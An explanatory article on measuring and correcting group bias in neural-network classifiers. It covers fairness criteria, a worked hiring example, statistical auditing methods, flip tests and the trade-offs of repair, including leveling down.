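# Auditing and repairing group bias in deep networks: why detecting bias does not correct it

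## Two different tasks: measuring a disparity and removing it

Group bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and white defendants. It matters because neural networks now help decide who gets a loan or a job interview and whose face matches a mugshot. Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020), in *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, cite tests of face recognition in which some algorithms produced false positives 10 or even 100 times as often for Asian or Black people as for white people.

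A fairness audit measures whether a model's outputs or errors differ between groups, and leaves the model unchanged. A repair alters an existing model, or its outputs, to reduce that difference. Repair is a different kind of task from estimating a disparity, because whoever does it must choose one of many possible changes and accept that change's other effects.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, carried out by layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. In an image classifier, early layers pick up edges and textures, and deeper ones pick up shapes and objects (Openja, Arcaini et al., *FairFLRep*, 2025). During training, an algorithm compares the network's answers with the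 correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, and they contain no written rule about race or gender that an engineer could find and delete.

For a yes-or-no decision, the last layer produces a score $R$, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that "yes" is more likely to be correct. Somebody then picks a threshold $t$, and the decision $\hat Y$ is 1 (select) if $R > t$ and 0 (reject) otherwise. The threshold is not part of the network, so moving it can change who gets selected without changing any weights.

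Many organizations never do the expensive part of the training themselves. They take a pretrained model, which someone else trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own task. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected metadata on 2,556,240 models from the public repository Hugging Face and built a family tree from the 685,139 that had a usable link to another model. Only 61,386 of those, about 9%, were base models. The rest descended from an earlier model through fine-tuning, small add-on modules, compression or merging. (Models with no recorded relatives are missing from the tree, and they may look different.)

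Cost is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year, and an older Epoch AI forecast had the largest training runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organizations could afford. These figures are for frontier models, and the cost argument is weak for a small network that scores rows of a spreadsheet, because retraining it costs almost nothing. But a company that has fine-tuned somebody else's model may also lack the original data and training code, in which case it has to correct any gap it finds between groups by modifying the model it has.

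### A running example and four definitions

Suppose an employer uses a network to screen 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 are qualified, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 300 are qualified. The network's true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants it selects, is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Its false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants it selects, is 0.1 in both groups.

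| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 500 × 0.8 = 400 | 300 × 0.6 = 180 |
| Unqualified and selected | 500 × 0.1 = 50 | 700 × 0.1 = 70 |
| Total selected | 450 | 250 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 25% |

Whether this network is biased against group B depends on which rates ought to be equal. $G$ denotes an applicant's group, and $Y = 1$ means that the applicant is actually qualified.

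**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = A) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = B)$$

The network fails, with selection rates of 0.45 and 0.25. Auditors often report the ratio of the two rates, here 0.25 / 0.45 ≈ 0.56, instead of the difference. Guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission set a floor of 0.80 for this ratio, known as the four-fifths threshold.

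In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity. An employer could satisfy it by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the share of members who are qualified. In the example, a network that never made a mistake would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, for a ratio of 0.60, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

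**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed, looks only at qualified people and requires equal true positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = A) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G = B)$$

The equal opportunity gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.20, which means the network rejects 60 more qualified applicants from group B than it would if it selected them at group A's rate. The difference in selection rates is also 0.20, but this is a coincidence.

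**Equalized odds** adds the unqualified. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, G = A) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = y, G = B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The example passes for $y = 0$ and fails for $y = 1$, so it fails overall. Savani and colleagues mistakenly remark that equal opportunity and equalized odds are identical when there are two groups and two labels. If both groups had a true positive rate of 0.8 but their false positive rates were 0.1 and 0.2, the network would satisfy equal opportunity and violate equalized odds.

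Both criteria allow the perfect predictor, which is an advantage, but they take the label $Y$ as the measure of merit. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, points out that target variables often reflect existing inequality, and equal error rates do no good when the label is bad.

**Calibration by group** concerns the scores before anyone applies a threshold. A score of $r$ should mean the same thing in every group:

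$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r, G = g) = r \quad \text{for every score } r \text{ and group } g$$

If a score is calibrated by group, about 70 of every 100 applicants who receive a score of 0.7 should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. The counts in the example can't show whether this holds, because they record decisions and not scores. Ordinary training often produces roughly calibrated scores. *Classification* reports that a standard model, fitted to US census data from three states without any fairness measures, had scores close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence that the other gaps are absent. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that outside special cases no score can be calibrated by group and also meet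 balance conditions similar to equalized odds.

### Where a correction can act

Engineers can intervene in the training data, the training process, the trained weights, or the outputs. Only the last two interventions repair an existing model.

*Pre-processing* changes the training data. One method relabels some of the examples that lie close to the line between yes and no. Deleting the group column tends to fail because other features carry the same information. In one of the textbook's examples, a network can predict gender from photographs of the retina. Pre-processing requires access to the training data and the means to train a model on the changed version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that it can remove informative data and flatten legitimate differences between subgroups.

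*In-processing* changes the training itself, for example by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the error that the algorithm minimizes. According to the textbook chapter, this approach has the best potential accuracy because the model learns the task and the constraint together. It also requires the most access, since it needs the raw data and the whole training pipeline.

Savani and colleagues introduced the term *intra-processing* for methods that take a trained network and a dataset and return a network with updated or augmented weights. The dataset can differ from the original training data, but the user must be able to read and overwrite the weights. Savani and colleagues tested several such methods against corrections of the outputs. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for documenting bias mitigation methods, instead uses the term for methods that act while the model is running and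 involve no further training. Changing a network's internal activations during use without changing its stored weights is better called an inference-time intervention.

*Post-processing* leaves the weights alone and adjusts scores or decisions, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed that constructing the rule requires only data on scores, groups and true outcomes, and that applying it to a new applicant requires only the applicant's score and group. The standard objection is that the rule openly treats people differently according to their group.

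Most research effort has gone to stages that the user of a pretrained model cannot change. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and found that 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some using more than one. They define post-processing as anything done to a trained model, so the 56 include both changes to weights and changes to outputs. The survey stops in July 2022 and covers only tabular data. For image generators, the survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes rewording the user's prompt as lightweight and possible without access to the model's internals. It describes fine-tuning as closer to the root of the bias but requiring a prohibitive amount of computation.

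### What each task needs

An audit can be done with very little access to a model. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the bare architecture and the trained model. They conclude that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained model, where the auditor can choose inputs and record the outputs. Training data alone is not enough, because the same data can yield many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

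*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) disputes that black-box testing is enough, and distinguishes three further kinds of access: grey-box (some internals, such as neuron activations), white-box (the full system) and outside-the-box (information about development and deployment). Cen and Alur concede that a black-box audit cannot establish what the developers intended. But black-box access is largely sufficient for measuring a group gap, because all four formulas above use only outputs, group membership and true outcomes, and demographic parity does not even need the outcomes. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) also shows theoretically that, for linear classifiers, an auditor can learn the fairness property even in cases where reconstructing the model is infeasible.

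Repair asks for more, and not only more access. Savani and colleagues write the goal of any debiasing algorithm as an objective to maximize:

$$\phi = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } \mu < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mu$ is the measured bias, $\rho$ is the model's performance and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable bias, say 0.05. Once an auditor has chosen a bias measure, they only have to compute $\mu$. In the running example, $\mu$ is 0.20 when measured by the equal opportunity gap. A repairer also has to choose how to measure $\rho$ and what value to give $\epsilon$, then search for a change to the network that scores well. The search needs its own data. Openja and colleagues use a repair set that the network did not see in training, and judge the result on a test set that was not used in training or repair.

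| | Audit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Decisions or scores, group labels, and true outcomes for error rates | The same, plus a target, a tolerance for lost accuracy and a separate repair set |
| Access | Black-box queries or records of past decisions | Control of the outputs, or permission to rewrite the weights |
| Output | An estimated gap | A changed model or decision rule |
| Test of success | The estimate is close to the true gap | A re-audit on fresh data finds a smaller gap at an acceptable cost to each group |
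| Typical failure | Missing or wrong group labels distort the estimate | The gap closes because results get worse for someone |

The bottom right cell is a danger because the objective does not record how the gap closed. In the example, a repair can bring the equal opportunity gap to zero either by selecting 60 more qualified people from group B or by rejecting 100 more qualified people from group A. The second route is called leveling down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that a report without separate results for each subgroup can record a fairness gain that came from making the model worse for everyone.

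Reversing individual decisions flagged as biased can reduce a disparity without removing it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a tool that marks a decision as biased if the outcome changes once the protected attributes and their explicit proxies are neutralized. The researchers then switched every flagged decision to its counterfactual outcome. On Adult, a standard dataset of census records for predicting income, the selection ratio rose from 0.078 to 0.449 for sex and from 0.386 to 0.582 for race. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the ratio rose from 0.645 to 0.703. The gains on Adult were large, but all three ratios stayed below 0.80. The researchers attribute the remaining disparity partly to features they had classed as merit, such as education and hours worked, which also correlate with sex and race. Reaching 0.80 would have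 meant deciding whether education should count for less, and a list of flagged decisions cannot settle that question. They recommend using the tool to detect and explain bias, with a person making the final decision, and advise against using it as an automatic corrector.

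## How an audit measures a disparity and how sure it can be

The 0.20 gap in the running example came from 800 qualified applicants. A different 800 applicants would have given a somewhat different number, so an auditor has to report an estimate and a range for how far off it could be. The estimate and the range both depend on choices the auditor makes before looking at any decisions.

### The steps of an audit

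*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three parties: the platform that runs the model, its users, and the auditor, who may be a regulator, a consulting firm or a group of users.

The auditor starts by choosing a population, because the size of a gap depends on both the model and the population it is tested on. If a network treats two groups differently only when applicants have a career break, the gap will be large in a pool where many applicants have one and close to zero in a pool of recent graduates. An audit on a public benchmark measures the gap on that benchmark, which may not resemble the people the model actually scores.

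The auditor next chooses the groups, the outcome and the metric. Calculating an error rate such as the true positive rate requires knowing who was qualified, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The auditor then has to judge who was qualified from another source, such as expert ratings of the applications, and any errors in those ratings carry over into the audit. It's best to fix the metric in advance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) warns that an auditor with many metrics to choose from can report the most flattering one, and it asks auditors to publish every metric they tested.

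Group labels are often missing, so auditors commonly infer them from other information, such as names. Heidemann and co-authors study how the resulting errors affect black-box audits of job advertising on social media. In the running example, suppose the inference puts a random 10% of each group's qualified applicants into the other group. The group labeled A now contains 450 people from A and 30 from B, and its true positive rate is (360 + 18) / 480 ≈ 0.79. The group labeled B contains 270 people from B and 50 from A, with a rate of (162 + 40) / 320 ≈ 0.63. The measured gap is about 0.16 instead of 0.20. Random mistakes shrink the measured gap by mixing the groups, but mistakes that correlate with the decision could make it smaller or larger.

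Finally, the auditor sends inputs to the model, or collects its past predictions on data held out from training, and computes the estimate. In the running example, the estimate is the equal opportunity gap of 0.20.

### How uncertain one gap is

A rate $\hat p$ estimated from $n$ randomly drawn people has a variance of about $\hat p(1-\hat p)/n$. The two groups are separate samples, so their variances add up, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum:

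$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{300}} = \sqrt{0.00032 + 0.00080} \approx 0.0335$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from roughly 0.13 to 0.27. An auditor who repeated the procedure many times would get an interval containing the true gap about 95% of the time. Zero is well outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

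Suppose the auditor looks at a subgroup of B with the same true positive rate of 0.6 but only 30 qualified members. The second term under the root becomes 0.24 / 30 = 0.008, the standard error rises to about 0.091, and the interval widens to about 0.02 to 0.38. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 30 people, so collecting more data on group A would barely help. With 10 qualified members, the interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.51. An auditor could then truthfully report "no significant gap" even though the data would also be compatible with a gap as large as 0.5.

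The formula relies on a normal approximation that becomes unreliable for small counts, so Ferrara and colleagues switch methods when either the group or the comparison group has fewer than 30 positive or 30 negative decisions. Their small-sample method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior that favors no particular rates and updates it with the observed counts. It then draws many plausible sets of rates from the updated distribution, computes the gap for each draw and keeps the middle 95% of the gaps. For the subgroup of 30, with 18 selected and 12 rejected, this method gives an interval of about 0.04 to 0.38, so the choice of method matters little here.

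Some groups are too small for any method to detect a disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many members of a group a model must reject before a test at the 5% level can detect a disadvantage in selection rates. If the model rejects half of all people, it must reject at least 9 members of a group of 10. If it rejects 90% of all people, as a selective employer might, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model rejects every member.

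Many audits ignore the uncertainty in the estimated gap and compare it with a fixed threshold. Ferrara and his co-authors tried a threshold of 0.1 on COMPAS and Adult, using 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. For one small COMPAS group, the gap exceeded the threshold in roughly half of the splits, so the verdict depended on which people were in the test data. On Adult, the threshold failed to flag a large group's disparity, which was below 0.1 but clearly different from zero.

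### Testing many subgroups at once

Separate audits of women and of Black applicants can find no problem even when Black women do badly, so there is good reason to test combinations. But the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands produce 89 groups, counting both broad groups such as women and narrow ones such as Black women over 50. (Each attribute can also be left unspecified, which gives 3 × 6 × 5 combinations, minus the one that includes everyone.) Even if the model treated everyone identically, testing each group at the 5% level would produce 4 or 5 false alarms on average.

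Because the groups overlap, false alarms come in clusters. A Black woman over 50 belongs to seven of the 89 groups, so a few unlucky decisions about people like her can raise several alarms together, which then look like independent confirmations of each other. The classic remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps false alarms rare, but it ignores the overlap between groups, so it misses more real gaps than it has to.

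Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the data. They define the disparity of a group $G$ as

$$\epsilon(G) = \mathbb{E}[L \mid G] - \theta$$

where $L$ is whatever the auditor measures (for a false positive rate, whether the model wrongly selected an unqualified person) and $\theta$ is a target such as the average over all groups. To get a lower bound for every group at once, they proceed as follows:

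1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. For every group, compute how far the disparity in the new dataset lies above the disparity in the original, scaled to account for the size of the group.
3. Write down the largest of these scaled errors.
4. Repeat hundreds of times, and take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the critical value $t^*$.

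The lower bound for each group is its estimated disparity minus a margin proportional to $t^*$, with wider margins for smaller groups. The bounds hold for all groups simultaneously because $t^*$ is at least as large as the worst error across all groups in 95% of the resamples. Overlapping groups need no separate treatment, because each resample is used for every group. The method requires only predictions on held-out data.

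As the sample grows, the probability that any of the bounds is wrong converges to exactly 5%. The bounds fail somewhat more often in small samples. In simulations where they should have held in 90% of trials, they held in 82% to 84% with 100 observations and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. The theory still holds for infinitely many groups if their definitions are simple enough, but finding the worst-treated group in a rich collection can be as hard as training a classifier.

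Requiring every statement to be correct is strict, but it suits certificates that a model performs adequately for a group, because a false certificate could hide real harm. For flagging possible problems, Cherian and Candès control only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ groups' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the first $k$ groups. Here $q$ is the tolerated share of false flags. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure to p-values computed differently.

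With $q$ = 10%, Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 defendants, looking for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average. They tested intersections of race, sex and age (58 groups by one count in the paper and 48 by another). Among Black defendants, the procedure flagged the younger groups, and it also flagged nearly every other group under 25. An audit by race alone would have found a racial gap but missed that much of the problem concerned young defendants in general.

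### Active auditing: choosing the queries

The methods so far take the audit data as given. If an auditor samples people at random and queries the model, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so an estimate ten times as precise needs a hundred times as many queries. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, released in September 2026, Ajarra and Basu try to improve on this rate by skipping queries whose answers the auditor can already work out. They estimate the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups.

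The algorithm, ALeBi, works with comparisons instead of individual decisions. With two groups, a comparison takes one person from each and equals +1 if the model selects only the person from A, −1 if it selects only the person from B, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average comparison equals the gap in selection rates, however the auditor pairs people up. In the running example it would be 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. The audit then runs like this:

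1. The auditor writes down a set of candidate functions, each of which predicts the comparison for any pair.
2. The auditor draws a random pair from a pool of cases.
3. If all remaining candidates predict the same comparison, the auditor skips the query. If they disagree, the auditor sends the pair to the model's owner, who returns only the comparison.
4. The auditor deletes every candidate that got the answer wrong and draws the next pair.
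5. At the end, the auditor picks any surviving candidate and averages its predictions.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the surviving candidate disagrees with the real model on at most a share $\epsilon$ of pairs. A single comparison can be wrong by at most 2, so the error that this adds to the estimated gap is at most $2\epsilon$. The number of queries depends mainly on a quantity $s$, the inter-group star number. Roughly, $s$ is the largest number of pairs for which each pair has its own candidate that differs from a common baseline on that pair and nowhere else. The only way to rule out such a candidate is to query its pair, so a large $s$ makes the audit expensive. When $s$ is finite, the required number of queries grows at most in proportion to

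$$s \log\frac{n}{s}, \qquad n \approx \frac{D + \log(4/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs drawn, $D$ is another measure of how rich the candidate set is, and $s$ is smaller than $n$. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 then adds relatively few queries.

The candidate set has to contain the true comparison function, but a set broad enough to cover everything a deep network might do could have a huge or infinite $s$. In that case, choosing the queries saves little or nothing.

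Ajarra and Basu tested linear models, random forests and multi-layer perceptrons (simple neural networks) on COMPAS, German credit records and a dataset of school students. After 1,000 queries, ALeBi generally had a much smaller error than random sampling. It also usually beat reconstructing the whole model, although reconstruction reached essentially zero error when it identified the right model from a finite list. On COMPAS, ALeBi's error was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier active method that handles only two groups and linear models. These errors can only be relative to the pool, because a few thousand defendants aren't enough to measure the gap in the wider population to five decimal places. The sampling error from the previous sections still applies.

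With ALeBi, the owner also reveals fewer individual predictions, which makes it harder for an auditor to copy the model. The auditor can also use the surviving candidate to see where the disparity is concentrated. On COMPAS, the estimated disparity was larger for non-white people with several prior arrests. Ajarra and Basu caution against reading such patterns as causal effects of the features.

### Tolerance-based auditing: certifying a violation above a margin

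With enough data, an auditor can detect a gap of half a percentage point, which hardly anyone would want to litigate. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, published in October, replace the question of whether a gap is zero with the question of whether it exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon_0$ that somebody sets in advance:

$$H_0: 0 \le \epsilon_G \le \epsilon_0 \qquad \text{versus} \qquad H_1: \epsilon_G > \epsilon_0$$

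In the running example, an ordinary one-sided 95% lower bound for the gap is 0.20 − 1.645 × 0.0335 ≈ 0.14. An auditor could certify a violation of a 0.10 tolerance but not of a 0.15 tolerance, even though the estimate of 0.20 is above both. For the subgroup with 30 qualified members, the lower bound is about 0.05, so the auditor could not certify a violation of either tolerance.

Tang and his co-authors compute their bound with empirical likelihood, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. For any candidate value of the disparity, they reweight the observations until the weighted average matches that value. The more the weights have to depart from equality, the worse the candidate fits the data. Their test, constrained empirical likelihood (CEL), compares the best fit among tolerable values with the best fit among all nonnegative values, and it certifies a violation when the tolerable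 values fit much worse. In large samples, the probability of a false certificate is $\alpha$ (say 5%) if the true disparity sits exactly at the tolerance, and it goes to zero for any fixed disparity below the tolerance. (Cherian and Candès use "certify" mainly for adequate performance. Here it means certifying a violation.)

This caution leads to missed violations, so the paper also offers two more sensitive tests for early warnings. In simulations, the extra sensitivity came with more false flags. Tang and his co-authors divided 1,000 observations among 26 groups, set the tolerance at 0.25 and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target of 5% false flags. When the data were normally distributed, with half the groups at the tolerance and half 0.25 above it, the most sensitive test found 58% of the violations and CEL found 19%. On average, about 16% of the sensitive test's flags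 were false, compared with 4% of CEL's. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the sensitive test flagged at least one group in 90% of runs, and CEL did so in 5%.

Some of the extra alerts are just noise. Both warning tests include a component built from differences between randomly paired members of the same group, and these differences average zero whatever the group's disparity is. This component sets off alerts at a fixed rate even when the disparity is far below the tolerance. In the same simulation with no disparity anywhere, the most sensitive test flagged at least one group in 30% of runs. Tang and colleagues state that an alert is not a certificate, and an auditor using these tests should plan to follow up on every alert with new data.

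On COMPAS, Tang and colleagues examined the positive predictive value, the share of defendants labeled high-risk who did reoffend. Using CEL, they found at the 90% level that this share was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, which certifies a violation of a 1-point tolerance but not of a 3-point one. They present this as a stronger result than the 1.87 points that Cherian and Candès had certified, but the comparison is doubtful. The two studies used samples of different sizes. The theory behind CEL also requires the reference value, here the share among white defendants, to be known or estimated with negligible error, but Tang and colleagues estimated it from white defendants in the same sample of 2,174. The bootstrap accounts for error in the reference by recomputing it in every resample.

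The same caution applies to the study's most striking subgroup result, that the positive predictive value for white women under 25 is at least 15.42 points below average. The study examined many subgroups, and its intervals are valid for each one separately but not for all of them together.

### Tests for individual discrimination

Software engineers often test for bias by changing a person's protected attribute, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the decision changes. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) describes the standard steps. The tester runs the program on a dataset and records the outcomes. The tester then copies each record, flips the protected attribute in the copy, adjusts any features that depend on it and runs the program on the copies. If a record and its copy get different outcomes, the pair is an individual discriminatory instance.

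Flipping attributes in existing records tests a network only on the people in the dataset. Testing tools go further by searching at random for new inputs where flipping an attribute changes the decision. They can find violations but can't prove that none exist. Verification tools translate the network into a system of equations and inequalities, and a solver then either finds a violation or proves that there is none anywhere in the input space. This requires a great deal of computation when the fairness requirements are complicated.

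HyFair, the tool presented in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), combines a solver with random search. The solver either proves the network fair or finds a first violation, and the random search then looks near that violation for worse ones. HyFair measures severity by trying every combination of protected attributes for one person, keeping everything else fixed, and counting how many clearly different scores the network gives. For one network trained on Adult, with 90 possible combinations, it found people who received up to 19 different scores depending only on their protected attributes. On average, only about 4 of 2,245 violations reached the maximum.

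These results differ from a group gap, and neither implies the other. If the hiring network in the running example has no input for group membership, flipping the attribute changes nothing and the network passes. The 0.20 gap remains, because other features can carry the same information. Openja and colleagues note that a deep network's internal representations can differ between groups even when nobody supplies the sensitive attribute. Conversely, if flipping the attribute helps 5% of the people in each group and hurts another 5%, one person in ten gets a decision that depends on group membership, but the two groups can still have identical selection rates. *Fairness Testing* (2017), which introduced the early testing tool Themis, therefore scores group discrimination and causal discrimination separately.

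The number of violations is also hard to interpret. A tool that generates its own inputs may report thousands of violations for combinations of features that no real applicant has, and a better search finds more violations even if the network is no worse. Knowing which features are involved can be more informative than the count. In experiments on deep networks, *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) found that for a given sensitive feature, one non-sensitive feature was involved in violations far more often than the others, and that it was hard to know in advance which one.

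Flip tests work best on tables, where the attribute is a column the tester can change. With a photograph, the tester has to produce an altered image, which may differ from the original in other ways too. With language models, the result can depend on the setting, and some hiring tests reveal bias only when the prompt is realistic.

### What outside access allows and hides

All the methods in this section except the verification tools work without access to the model's weights. With only the model's answers, an auditor can estimate a gap, give an interval for it, correct for testing many subgroups, certify that the gap exceeds a margin and find the kinds of cases where it is largest. But the auditor sees only the answers the platform chooses to return, and a platform that knows an audit is coming can prepare for it, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues discuss.

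An auditor with only outside access also can't tell which part of the system produces the gap. Garcia Bourrée and her co-authors treat the whole decision system as a single function, including the data preparation and any business rules. This is sensible for measuring a disparity, since applicants experience the whole system and not just the network. But a measured gap of 0.20 could come from the network's weights, from the threshold on its scores, or from a rule that rejects anyone with a break in employment before the network sees the application.

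## Why a measured gap does not say what to change

Any of several faults could produce the 0.20 gap in the running example. An engineer who corrects the gap without knowing its cause can leave the fault in place or make the decisions worse.

### Different faults behind the same number

The network may have seen too few examples of group B in training, and more data would then be the obvious remedy. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found that scarcity does less harm than people usually assume. In five tabular and two medical imaging datasets, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data but not the test data. They also relabeled positive members of that group as negative. Wrong labels did more harm than missing people, especially when combined with proxies, features that reveal a person's group. Most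 of the models were simple, such as random forests, so the ranking of causes may differ in deep networks.

Wrong labels are hard to notice because auditors usually rely on the same labels. Suppose 100 of the 700 applicants labeled unqualified in B are actually qualified, and the network selects 10 of them. Its true positive rate in B is then 190 / 400 = 0.475, and the real gap is about 0.33. Fitting the network to the existing labels would count the other 90 rejections as correct, so someone has to correct the labels first.

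The damage from wrong labels also depends on how easily a network can tell the groups apart. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), 25% of the positive cases in one group were wrongly labeled negative during training. When the AUROC was below 0.9, test accuracy did not fall significantly, because the network had to learn one rule for everybody and most of the labels were still consistent with the right rule. When the groups were easier to distinguish, accuracy fell more for the mislabeled group.

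Sometimes the network ranks people equally well in both groups, and the gap appears only when somebody applies a threshold. For example, if group B has fewer qualified members, its scores will tend to be lower, and a shared threshold will exclude more of its qualified applicants. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier on top of a pretrained image network. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC. But at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

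Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test whether new thresholds would remove the differences. A difference in ranking can also be real even if it is not statistically significant.

In the running example, group B has a lower true positive rate than group A but the same false positive rate. The threshold can't fully explain this gap, because raising a threshold normally lowers both rates. At this operating point, the network is worse at separating qualified from unqualified applicants in group B than in group A.

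### Three ways to correct the running example

| | Original | Raise B's true positive rate to 0.8 | Lower A's true positive rate to 0.6 | Select 45% of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A / B | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.8 / up to 1.0 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / at least 0.21 |
| Selection rate, A / B | 45% / 25% | 45% / 31% | 35% / 25% | 45% / 45% |
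| Qualified people selected | 580 | 640 | 480 | up to 700 |

Raising group B's true positive rate to 0.8 selects 60 more qualified people and satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds. But the groups' selection rates still differ by 14 points, and their ratio of 0.69 is below the four-fifths threshold.

Leveling down, by lowering A's true positive rate to 0.6, satisfies the same two criteria but rejects 100 more qualified people from group A. It also shrinks the selection gap to 10 points, so anyone who compared the two corrections only by their remaining gaps would choose the worse one.

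The better correction is also harder. Lowering the threshold for group B would also accept more of its unqualified applicants, so keeping the false positive rate at 0.1 requires a network that judges B's applicants more accurately. If an employer can only move thresholds and insists on a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, it can equalize the true positive rates only by lowering A's.

Selecting 45% of group B achieves demographic parity, but B has only 300 qualified applicants. Even if the network selected all of them, the other 150 places would go to unqualified people, giving a false positive rate of 150 / 700 ≈ 21%. Group A's rate is 10%, so this correction violates equalized odds.

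### Why the criteria conflict

The third correction fails for a general reason. If $\pi$ is a group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified, then

$$\text{selection rate} = \pi \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{FPR}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap in their selection rates is

$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

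After the first correction, the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the 14 points in the table. It can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, meaning qualified people have no better chance than unqualified ones. Otherwise, demographic parity and equalized odds are incompatible.

Calibration by group conflicts with balanced errors in a similar way. The special cases in the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, where the two can hold together, are equal base rates and perfect prediction. A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate $\pi$. Suppose that qualified people have an average score of $x$ in both groups and unqualified people an average of $y$. Then each group must satisfy

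$$\pi = \pi x + (1-\pi)y$$

Two different values of $\pi$ can both satisfy this only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms, and an approximate version covers scores that nearly meet the conditions. More training or a better repair method therefore can't remove the need to choose a criterion.

### Leveling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate leveling down with a hypothetical lung cancer prediction system that misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first move borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, further changes of this kind would reduce accuracy too much, and part of the gap remains. The developers can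 still close it by moving borderline white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". This helps no Black patients, and some white patients lose the follow-up that would have found their cancer.

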